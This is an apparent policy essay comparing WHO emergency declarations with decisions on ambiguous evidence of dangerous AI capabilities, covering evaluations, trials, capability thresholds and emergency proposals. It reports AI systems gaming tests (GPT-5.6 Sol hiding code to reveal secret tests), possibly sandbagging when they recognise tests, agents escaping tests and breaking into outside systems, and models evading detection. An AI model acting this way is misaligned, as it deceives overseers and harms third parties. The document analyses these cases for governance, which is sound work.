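The divided committee of January 2020 asked for a different remedy, an intermediate alert below the level of an emergency. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had proposed one in 2015, partly so that WHO would convene a committee earlier in a crisis, and WHO (2015) passed the proposal to a review committee. When the COVID-19 committee advised declaring an emergency on 30 January, it asked WHO to keep exploring the idea without reopening negotiations on the treaty. When the treaty was later renegotiated, member states rejected a version of the idea called the "early action alert".

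An intermediate alert is useful only if it averts enough harm to justify the damage it does when the threat is false. Suppose a false alert does a tenth as much damage as a false emergency declaration, and that an alert averts 5% of the harm from a real threat while a declaration averts 20%. The alert is then the best choice when the probability that the threat is real is between about 2% and 6%. WHO should stay silent below that range and declare an emergency above it. If the alert averts only 1% of the harm, it is not the best choice at any probability.

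The record on MERS suggests that the effect could be that small. The committee repeatedly stated its concern and gave detailed technical advice, which amounted to an informal intermediate alert, yet South Korea relaxed its checks on travellers four weeks after one of these statements. A formal intermediate level that came with funding might have more effect.

Extra levels can also confuse people. The 2011 reviewers called the influenza scale "needlessly complex" because it had more stages than distinct responses. An intermediate level would avoid that problem if it triggered specific steps, such as releasing emergency funds or sending tests to neighbouring countries.

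The harder problem is that a divided committee may choose an intermediate alert to avoid an argument. Members who thought an emergency premature on 23 January 2020 would surely have voted for such an alert, and some who wanted an emergency might have settled for it. The world would have had a warning a week earlier, but the full declaration might then have come later than 30 January, because the committee could have told itself it had already acted.

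Governments may also wait for the highest level of alert before acting. In February 2020 an international health emergency was the highest alert WHO could legally issue, but many people did not know this, and pressure grew on WHO to use the word "pandemic", which had no meaning in the Regulations. The ordinary emergency is now the lower of two levels, below a "pandemic emergency". When Tedros declared an emergency over Ebola in May 2026 and said that it was not a pandemic emergency, distant countries could reasonably conclude that they were in little danger. If he said the same in the first weeks of a new respiratory virus, they might draw the same conclusion and lose another month.

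## What does ambiguous evidence of a dangerous AI capability look like?

Using the declaration threshold requires an estimate of how likely a threat is to be real. Outbreak committees based their estimates on patients, blood samples and travellers. For an AI system, the estimate has to come from capability evidence, meaning test results, trials and incidents that bear on what the system can do.

The companies that build the most capable AI models already collect evidence about dangerous capabilities before they release a model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next threshold is "Critical". Staff have to decide whether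 each new model has crossed a threshold, and the evidence is often mixed.

### How each kind of evidence can mislead

The simplest way to test a model for a dangerous ability is to give it sample tasks and score the results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model is in practice. Scores can be too high because real work is messier than a test, or because the model saw the answers in its training data. They can be too low if the model refuses a task it could do, so developers also test versions not trained to refuse. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which could hide a dangerous ability.

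Cut-off scores don't remove the need for judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had scored 0.81. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 scored lower because its answers were shorter and skipped some steps, not because it was worse at virology.

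Trials with human participants come closer to testing whether a model helps somebody do harm, but they are slow and expensive, so most are small. In one of Anthropic's trials, on new chemical weapons, seven chemists used the model and three had only the internet. In another exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using AI, designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three pairs with one. This suggests that the model made up for missing expertise, but all six pairs had the model, so nobody knows how they would have compared without it.

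Developers also ask specialists to probe a model and judge how much it would help an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, experts rated the attack scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible, but they were grading their own work. Experts' forecasts can also be wrong. Before a trial of AI help with laboratory work, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI would complete the main tasks, but only 5% did.

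Real incidents are the hardest evidence to dismiss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But what happens in an incident also depends on safeguards, and OpenAI believes the ones in its public products would have prevented this break-in. A lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety, since perhaps nobody has tried an attack or noticed one. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

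### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act early may adopt useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

This resembles the choice between declaring an emergency now and waiting for a study, but the evidence on AI may still be inconclusive when it arrives, or may describe a model that a more capable one has already replaced. The *International AI Safety Report* doesn't say which error is worse, because its remit excludes policy recommendations.

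Unnecessary safeguards cause problems, as false alarms do. OpenAI has warned users that safety checks on its GPT-6 Astra model may slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems against attack.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with potentially dangerous laboratory biology took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report recruiting 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters off, as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried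 to produce was harmless.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The trial's results are too imprecise to show whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

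The main result is only weak evidence about whether AI helped, as a rough calculation shows. Nine people succeeded, four of them from the AI group. If AI made no difference, each success was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance of exactly four coming from the AI group was about 24%. If AI doubled the success rate, about two-thirds of the successes should have come from that group, and the chance of exactly four was about 10%. The result was therefore about 2.4 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate. Someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand should still give doubling nearly a 30% chance.

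Some of the other results suggest a benefit. More people with AI successfully grew cells (69% against 55%), though this too could be chance. They also got further on average, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis.

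The trial may also understate what AI can do for a determined attacker. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never showed them a photograph of their work. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong materials, though newer models may make these mistakes less often. On the other hand, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would also have to buy materials and set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

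A company could cite this trial as evidence that its models are safe, and a critic could cite it as evidence that they may more than double a novice's chances, without either misquoting it.

### An estimate between 11 and 270 hours

METR had plenty of data on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI gave it to test in 2026, but couldn't decide how to score it. METR usually measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

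GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark the work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's capability depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
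|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting these attempts as successes treats finding the answer key as equal to doing the work. The right choice also depends on the danger being assessed. For software research, the cheating is mostly noise, but for hacking it is arguably evidence of the dangerous skill itself, because the model found and exploited weaknesses in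 a computer system.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but it depended on the assumption that the model was not a sudden jump in capability, which an independent measurement should check.

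### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical" in 25 days

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

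On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. Without waiting for firmer evidence, it tightened security around the model, monitored its actions during training and testing, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence "preliminary".

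OpenAI had made its decision by 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the reasons. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Staff worried that details of those flaws had been in its training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of the protected area of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

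This sequence is the closest AI has come to the Zika declaration, because OpenAI acted on a strong suspicion and confirmation came soon afterwards. But OpenAI was applying its own definition to its own results. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the expert assessments that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. Whether that meets the threshold is a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a developer in a hurry could have used the word "many" to justify the opposite one.

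### Designations and refusals

Developers had acted on suspicions before OpenAI did so in its August announcement. In a precautionary designation, a developer treats an AI system as having crossed a capability threshold because the developer cannot rule out a crossing. The table lists several of these decisions alongside one firm designation and two refusals.

| Date | Model | Danger | Decision | Main reason given |
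|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Stronger safeguards as a precaution | Much better test results than the previous model |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Helping novices cause severe biological harm (High) | Precautionary designation | No "definitive evidence", but a severe possible harm |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks (High) | Precautionary designation | Could not rule it out |
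| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Replacing rare experts on new chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed | Weak at new ideas and at strategic judgement |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Cyberattacks (Critical) | Crossed | Exploited unknown flaws in hardened software |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Same as Mythos 5 | Not crossed | Falls short of replacing rare experts, "with some uncertainty" |

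Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters that block help with such weapons and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. According to its accompanying report, Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed them because it had done so much better than its predecessor on key tests. The company also wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became essential. Like mosquito control in the Zika emergency, they would have some value even if the suspicion was wrong. Anthropic said it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold for requiring them.

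OpenAI reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but one employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards, according to Fortune (2025).

Cybersecurity designations came later. OpenAI judged that an earlier coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, did not reach High, but expected its models to do so soon. In February 2026, it could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, so it designated the model High as a precaution. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026), which sounds like a finding. Margaret Chan was more careful when she called the link between Zika and birth defects suspected but unproven.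 Without that care, the public can't tell a precaution from a discovery, and the precaution will look like a mistake if the suspicion turns out wrong.

It is still unclear whether the 2025 designations were false alarms. Hong and colleagues' trial, which included Claude Opus 4, found no clear benefit to novices but couldn't exclude a large one. A developer also has less reason to find out once safeguards are in place. Anthropic writes that it may then analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed the threshold, because its risk assessment no longer depends on the answer. That is sensible for the company, but it means a precaution can leave the question unresolved for years.

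### The refusal of June 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts without whom even a well-funded team would probably fail.

Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Its strongest evidence that the model did cross CB-2 was the crop disease exercise. Independent experts estimated that the plans produced there in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The model also did better than Anthropic's other models at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble properly, and several specialists said it did work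 they would otherwise have sought from a consultant.

But the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new. It tended to be too optimistic, and it went ahead with plans even after detecting flaws in them. In the trial in which five teams used the model to plan a biological attack, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also expected the model to be less impressive in ordinary use than in tests. Before release, Anthropic had no way to check whether the model's biological designs would work.

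Anthropic used a different burden of proof for each threshold. It said it would treat the model as having crossed CB-1 unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary. For CB-2, it weighed the evidence and decided that the model fell short. It would have struggled to rule out that the model had crossed CB-2, since it thought that replacing world-class experts "may now be possible in a few areas". A higher standard of proof can be reasonable for a more drastic threshold, but CB-2 also concerns the greater harm, which is an argument for more caution.

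Despite the refusal, Anthropic added new filters for advanced biology to Fable 5, the version for general use, because it believed that the model could significantly help capable, well-funded attackers. It offered Mythos 5, the version without those filters, only to vetted users. It still thought a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for instance by stealing it. It rated the overall risk from new weapons as low but higher than for any earlier model. The committee on Ebola in Congo took a similar position in June 2019, when it asked for more action without advising a declaration.

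Anthropic came to the same conclusion about the successor, Mythos 5.1, in September, and kept the same biological safeguards for general users.

### How the evidence differs from that on outbreaks

Governments that withheld MERS data still had a treaty duty to report cases, and laboratories abroad could study any virus that crossed a border. But outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access. The developer also sets the capability threshold, chooses the tests and decides what the results mean. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves and that most AI risk management remains voluntary.

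Outsiders can check the evidence only in limited ways. The public can test a model after its release, but usually with the safeguards switched on, which hide the ability in question. METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual restrictions and a record of the model's reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The studies of Zika in Brazil, French Polynesia and returning travellers were easier to trust because separate teams examined separate patients.

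Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. What scientists learned about Zika in 2007 was still useful in 2016. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and by June Anthropic was assessing a far more capable model. A new trial would need about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as theirs, to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%. It would take longer to organise, and its results would describe even older models. A model's abilities can also grow without retraining if users find better instructions or connect it to better tools.

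AI is easier to study than an outbreak in one respect, because researchers can run the same test on the same model as often as they like, while nobody can repeat an outbreak under different conditions. Repeated testing helps most in cybersecurity, where a test can prove that a capability exists because an attack on a copy of real software either works or doesn't. OpenAI took 25 days to satisfy itself about Astra, whereas it took ten weeks after the Zika declaration to reach a confident judgement about the cause.

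A failed test shows much less than a successful one, because the testers may have given poor instructions or the model may have recognised the test and held back, which a virus cannot do. In biology, even a success is hard to confirm, since nobody can responsibly build and release a new weapon to check whether a model's design works. A developer that suspects a dangerous ability can therefore often expect to find out within weeks if the ability is in cybersecurity, but may have to decide what to do without ever finding out if it is in biology.

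## When should an AI emergency be declared on ambiguous evidence?

No international body has the power to declare an AI emergency. If someone used an AI model to make a virus and the virus began to spread, WHO could declare an emergency over the outbreak, because the International Health Regulations cover disease from any cause. But WHO would have no authority over the model. No similar treaty covers a cyberattack by AI agents or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

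### What governments and scientists had proposed by December 2026

Much of the recent activity stems from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In other incidents, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. The incidents alarmed the public, and some politicians who had resisted stricter rules began to ask who could stop a dangerous system.

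In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure, for instance, Washington could use it to assure Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. But the agreement gives neither side the power to declare an emergency. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that the real questions were whether the text defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end".

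Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An international body with power over American developers therefore looks unlikely for now.

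On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). They also wanted developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first. The registry could supply some of the evidence for declaring an emergency, but the proposal, as reported, doesn't give the body the power to declare one.

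California has gone furthest towards emergency powers. In September its governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies how to require a "kill switch" for dangerous AI systems, two years after he vetoed a bill that included one (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' recommendations, published on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain its own system, and companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The legislature would still have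 to pass the recommendations into law. If it does, California's governor may have more practical power over a dangerous model than any international organisation, because several of the largest AI companies are in the state.

These proposals cover who should act and with what powers, but not how strong the evidence must be. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response.

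### A test with eight criteria

Gomez and Machado, researchers at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, give the most detailed answer so far in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* They outline eight criteria that assessors would apply in order.

| Criterion | What the assessors ask |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident are we? |
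| 2. Scope | Does existing law exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that we should assess them together? |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
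| 6. Spread | Does containing the incident require international coordination? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results of assessing an incident. Assessors "escalate" an incident that needs international coordination, issue an "alert" if sharing information or offering help is enough, and "discard" the rest.

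Criterion 3 allows escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues justify this when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single organisation can see both the risk and its result. For example, a developer may notice that its model has helped someone work on a biological weapon, but it can't see what that person does next.

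The team's precedent is the list of diseases, such as smallpox, for which a single case obliges a state to notify WHO. That precedent only partly supports the criterion, because WHO may well conclude after a notification that there is no emergency, whereas a decision to escalate already means that the incident needs an international response. The condition that severe harm be "likely" is also stricter than it may appear, because a probability of a few per cent can be enough to declare an emergency when the possible harm is very large.

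Current laws mostly cover AI incidents only after they have caused harm. Under SB 53, California's AI safety law of 2025, a leak of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, according to Gomez and colleagues. The developer is poorly placed to know whether a leak has done so. The European Union's AI Act has a similar requirement for nearly all the incidents it covers. The clearest exception is SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

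Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten cases and rated five "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The method worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part, such as an espionage campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude against infrastructure in several countries. It was less clear-cut when the evidence was doubtful. One case rated "discard" was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities had stopped. Nobody had confirmed that AI had helped the accused, who already knew some toxicology.

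Zika might have failed at the same point in February 2016, because the virus was then only a suspected cause of the birth defects. But the criteria let assessors state how confident they are about causation, so the outcome would depend on how much confidence they require.

Slow, widespread harms are also difficult cases. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Harm on that scale crosses borders all the time, so treating it as a trigger would create a permanent emergency. WHO's emergency over polio, also a standing problem, is now in its thirteenth year. Gomez and colleagues suggest reacting only when widespread AI harm rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud.

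The criteria apply to incidents, which is their main limitation when the evidence about a model's capabilities is ambiguous. Gomez and colleagues recognise that a developer may discover a danger in its own tests before releasing a model, but they consider escalation only once the danger appears in use. OpenAI's suspicion about Astra in August 2026 came from tests of an unreleased model, so it probably wouldn't have qualified for assessment.

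### Deciding the response in advance

Another proposal does start from capability evidence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that China require AI developers to commit in advance to specific safety measures at each capability threshold, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and these commitments would belong to the first two. Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

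People can agree on such a commitment without agreeing on how likely a disaster is, because they only need to settle what a developer should do if its tests show a certain ability. But somebody still has to decide whether an ambiguous result means a model has crossed the capability threshold, and developers can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive. Zhang and colleagues report that 20 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and that eight of them had not done so. They also point out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They conclude that the law should require such policies.

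They use "emergency" to mean something close to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction or an AI system that has escaped and is copying itself. By that definition, crossing a capability threshold is a reason to prepare but not yet an emergency.

### The case for waiting for verified findings

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that lawmakers should limit emergency powers over AI before a crisis tempts anyone to abuse them. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and warns that officials may start using emergency powers before there is an emergency. Its proposals concern US governors, but the argument applies more widely.

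Cato wants an objective trigger, which would be a finding by a technical body with no ties to the company involved, for instance that AI has disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a company's internal warning that nobody independent has examined. Cato also wants a declaration to lapse after about 14 days unless the legislature approves it, and each renewal to require fresh evidence. The law would exclude the most sweeping powers, such as seizing property. Cato notes that several states restricted their governors' emergency powers only after governors had used them in the COVID-19 pandemic.

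The argument for a high threshold is strongest where a declaration brings coercive powers. A WHO declaration gives the Director-General no authority to suspend laws or take over a company, but many American governors could do both after declaring an emergency, so a false alarm by a governor could do much more damage. It therefore makes sense to set a higher threshold for governors than for WHO.

The demand for a verified finding is harder to accept for dangers that have not yet done any harm. A disrupted power grid is easy to verify because the attack has already happened, but an independent body can't assess an unreleased model within hours. Cato replies that none of its reforms would stop a governor from acting in the first hours of a real crisis. That is true of the time limits, but not obviously of the demand for a verified finding.

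### Three rules applied to Astra

The decisions on Zika, MERS and Ebola in Congo suggest three rules that give different answers on the same evidence. What follows is only an illustration, because nobody could have declared an AI emergency on 7 August 2026 and no WHO committee ever wrote down a rule as simple as these.

On that day, after only a few days of tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. An international committee meeting then with the same evidence would have faced the same uncertainty.

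Under the **Zika rule**, which is to declare an emergency in order to resolve an unknown, the committee would probably declare one. The possible harm was serious, further tests could settle the question within weeks, and some precautions, such as fixing flaws in important software, would be useful even if Astra proved less capable than feared. The comparison is imperfect because doctors in Brazil were trying to explain harm that had already occurred, while Astra had harmed nobody. OpenAI was also already doing the necessary research, so a declaration would have helped mainly by giving outsiders access to the model.

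Under the **MERS rule** of waiting for demonstrated spread, the committee would not declare an emergency. The nearest equivalent to sustained transmission would be attacks by Astra outside the laboratory, or copies of it beyond OpenAI's control, and there was no evidence of either. As with MERS, this evidence would arrive only after the best time to act. The delay might be worse with AI, because one stolen copy could be enough to cause an emergency.

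Under the Congo rule, a committee declares an emergency only if doing so would help, so the decision depends on what it counts as help. If it counted only new legal powers, it would find nothing to gain, because OpenAI was already restricting the model, much as Congo and Uganda were already sharing information in June 2019. If it also counted publicity, it might expect a declaration to make hospitals and software companies fix their systems sooner. It would then have to consider the harm publicity could do, such as encouraging spies to try to steal the model.

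By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached its Critical threshold. The evidence was much stronger, but under the Zika rule the case for an emergency would be weaker, because the tests had removed the uncertainty. A committee that followed only this rule could declare an emergency over a suspicion and end it once the suspicion was confirmed. WHO did almost that with Zika, though it had a permanent programme to take over the work. An AI committee would need something similar ready.

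### Which assumption decides the answer

The declaration threshold helps explain why the rules disagree. It is met when p, the probability that the threat is real, exceeds F / (F + eL). As before, F is the harm from a false alarm, L is the harm from a real threat, and e is the share of L that a declaration would avert.

A threat is real only if it would cause the feared harm without a declaration. For AI, p is therefore the probability that the model has the dangerous capability multiplied by the probability that a model with that capability would cause the harm. The second probability is easy to overlook, but a capable model might never cause the harm, because its developer keeps it secure or nobody misuses it.

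Suppose the committee thought there was a 50% chance that Astra had the capability, and a 20% chance that it would then cause a disaster. Then p is 10%. Let L be 100, F be 1 and e be 20%. All these numbers are invented. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Probability that the threat is real (p) | Declaration threshold | Declare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | Yes |
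| Tests confirm the capability | 20% | 5% | Yes |
| A capable model has only a 2% chance of causing a disaster | 1% | 5% | No |
| A declaration averts 5% of the harm instead of 20% | 10% | 17% | No |
| A false alarm costs five times as much | 10% | 20% | No |

Confirming the capability, which OpenAI spent 25 days on, doesn't change the decision here. If the committee starts with p at 50%, confirmation can at most double it, whereas the committee's guesses about the other quantities could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The tests were still worth doing, because if they had shown convincingly that Astra lacked the capability, p would have fallen almost to zero and there would have been no emergency to declare.

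Each rule depends on a different assumption. The Congo rule leads to a refusal when e is close to zero. Under the Zika rule, F is small because the committee can end a false alarm once the tests are done. The MERS rule makes sense if a model that stays in the laboratory is unlikely to cause a disaster, or if a later declaration would work nearly as well.

The committee could test that last assumption. With the original numbers, the expected harm is 8.9 units if it declares at once. If it waits 25 days for conclusive tests and declares only if Astra has the capability, the expected harm is 8.4 units, provided a declaration is still as effective. Waiting remains the better choice as long as e has not fallen below 15%. While Astra was secured on OpenAI's computers, e might hardly have changed, but it could have fallen sharply if someone had copied the model on the second day. So on 7 August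 the committee would have learned more about whether to wait by inspecting OpenAI's security than by testing the model's hacking skills again.

### Where AI differs from an outbreak

Gomez and colleagues observe that AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger early, and that they have the least incentive to report it. A lack of evidence should therefore reassure a committee less than it would if independent laboratories had looked for the danger. The committee should require less evidence as a result, at least for demanding access to a model. A developer's warning deserves some weight because it usually goes against the company's commercial interest. But it may also be good publicity or a way to bring restrictions on rivals, so it is weaker grounds for restricting other companies.

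**Once a model's weights leak, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.** A stolen file can be copied indefinitely, so a leak can't be contained the way health workers can end an Ebola outbreak, by isolating every patient. This is a reason to set a lower threshold before the weights leak, when security measures can still prevent most of the harm. After a leak, it is a reason to set a higher threshold for any measure aimed at the original model, since shutting that down would achieve little. A declaration might still help by warning potential victims. Copies also need powerful computers to run, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out such computers could watch for escaped models. This would be of little use against a government that ran a stolen model on its own machines.

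**There are no past cases.** WHO could compare the Ebola outbreak of 2018 with many earlier ones. A committee on AI would have to guess p, e and L with almost nothing to check its guesses against. By itself, this is not a reason to wait or a reason for precaution, though people often treat it as one or the other. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the committee should act as if it were 10%. But the lack of past cases makes information more valuable, which lowers the threshold for measures that produce information. Governments would also judge all later declarations by the first, which is a reason to set a higher threshold for drastic measures.

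**A false alarm could restrict a whole industry.** A mistaken declaration over a virus mostly hurts the affected countries' trade and travel. A mistaken AI emergency could halt work on many models unrelated to the suspected danger, including models that people use to defend computer systems. This is the clearest argument for a higher threshold. If F rises from 1 to 10 in the example, the threshold rises from 5% to 33%. However, F depends on the measures that follow a declaration. Requiring one company to delay one model for a month would do far less harm than stopping all advanced AI training.

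Together, these differences favour acting early on weak evidence when the measures are reversible and impose little burden, but requiring much stronger evidence for broad restrictions.

### Making the choice less stark

A committee that can choose only whether to declare an emergency has to use one threshold for everything. Several changes to the design of a declaration could avoid this.

The most useful step may be to declare an investigation before an emergency. A developer's credible suspicion would be enough to open one. The company would then have to give outside testers access to the model and keep it secure until they finished. For Astra, the investigation might have taken about a month. It would have had most of the advantages of the Zika rule without suggesting to the world that a disaster was under way.

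Developers who expect an investigation may stop looking for dangerous capabilities or stop announcing them. Mandatory testing and reporting would make this less likely. Some investigations, especially in biology, will be inconclusive, so the rules should specify beforehand what happens in that case. Otherwise the company will argue that an inconclusive result clears its model, and its critics will argue the opposite.

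Expiry dates limit the harm from a false alarm by ending it automatically. WHO's temporary recommendations lapse after three months, and Cato proposes a limit of 14 days. A short limit suits AI quite well, since new models quickly replace old ones. It could also settle part of the dispute between Cato and those who want early action. A committee could declare an emergency on suspicion, but the declaration would lapse unless independent assessors confirmed the danger. A company might try to outlast the deadline by giving the assessors poor access, so the period should start only when they have the model.

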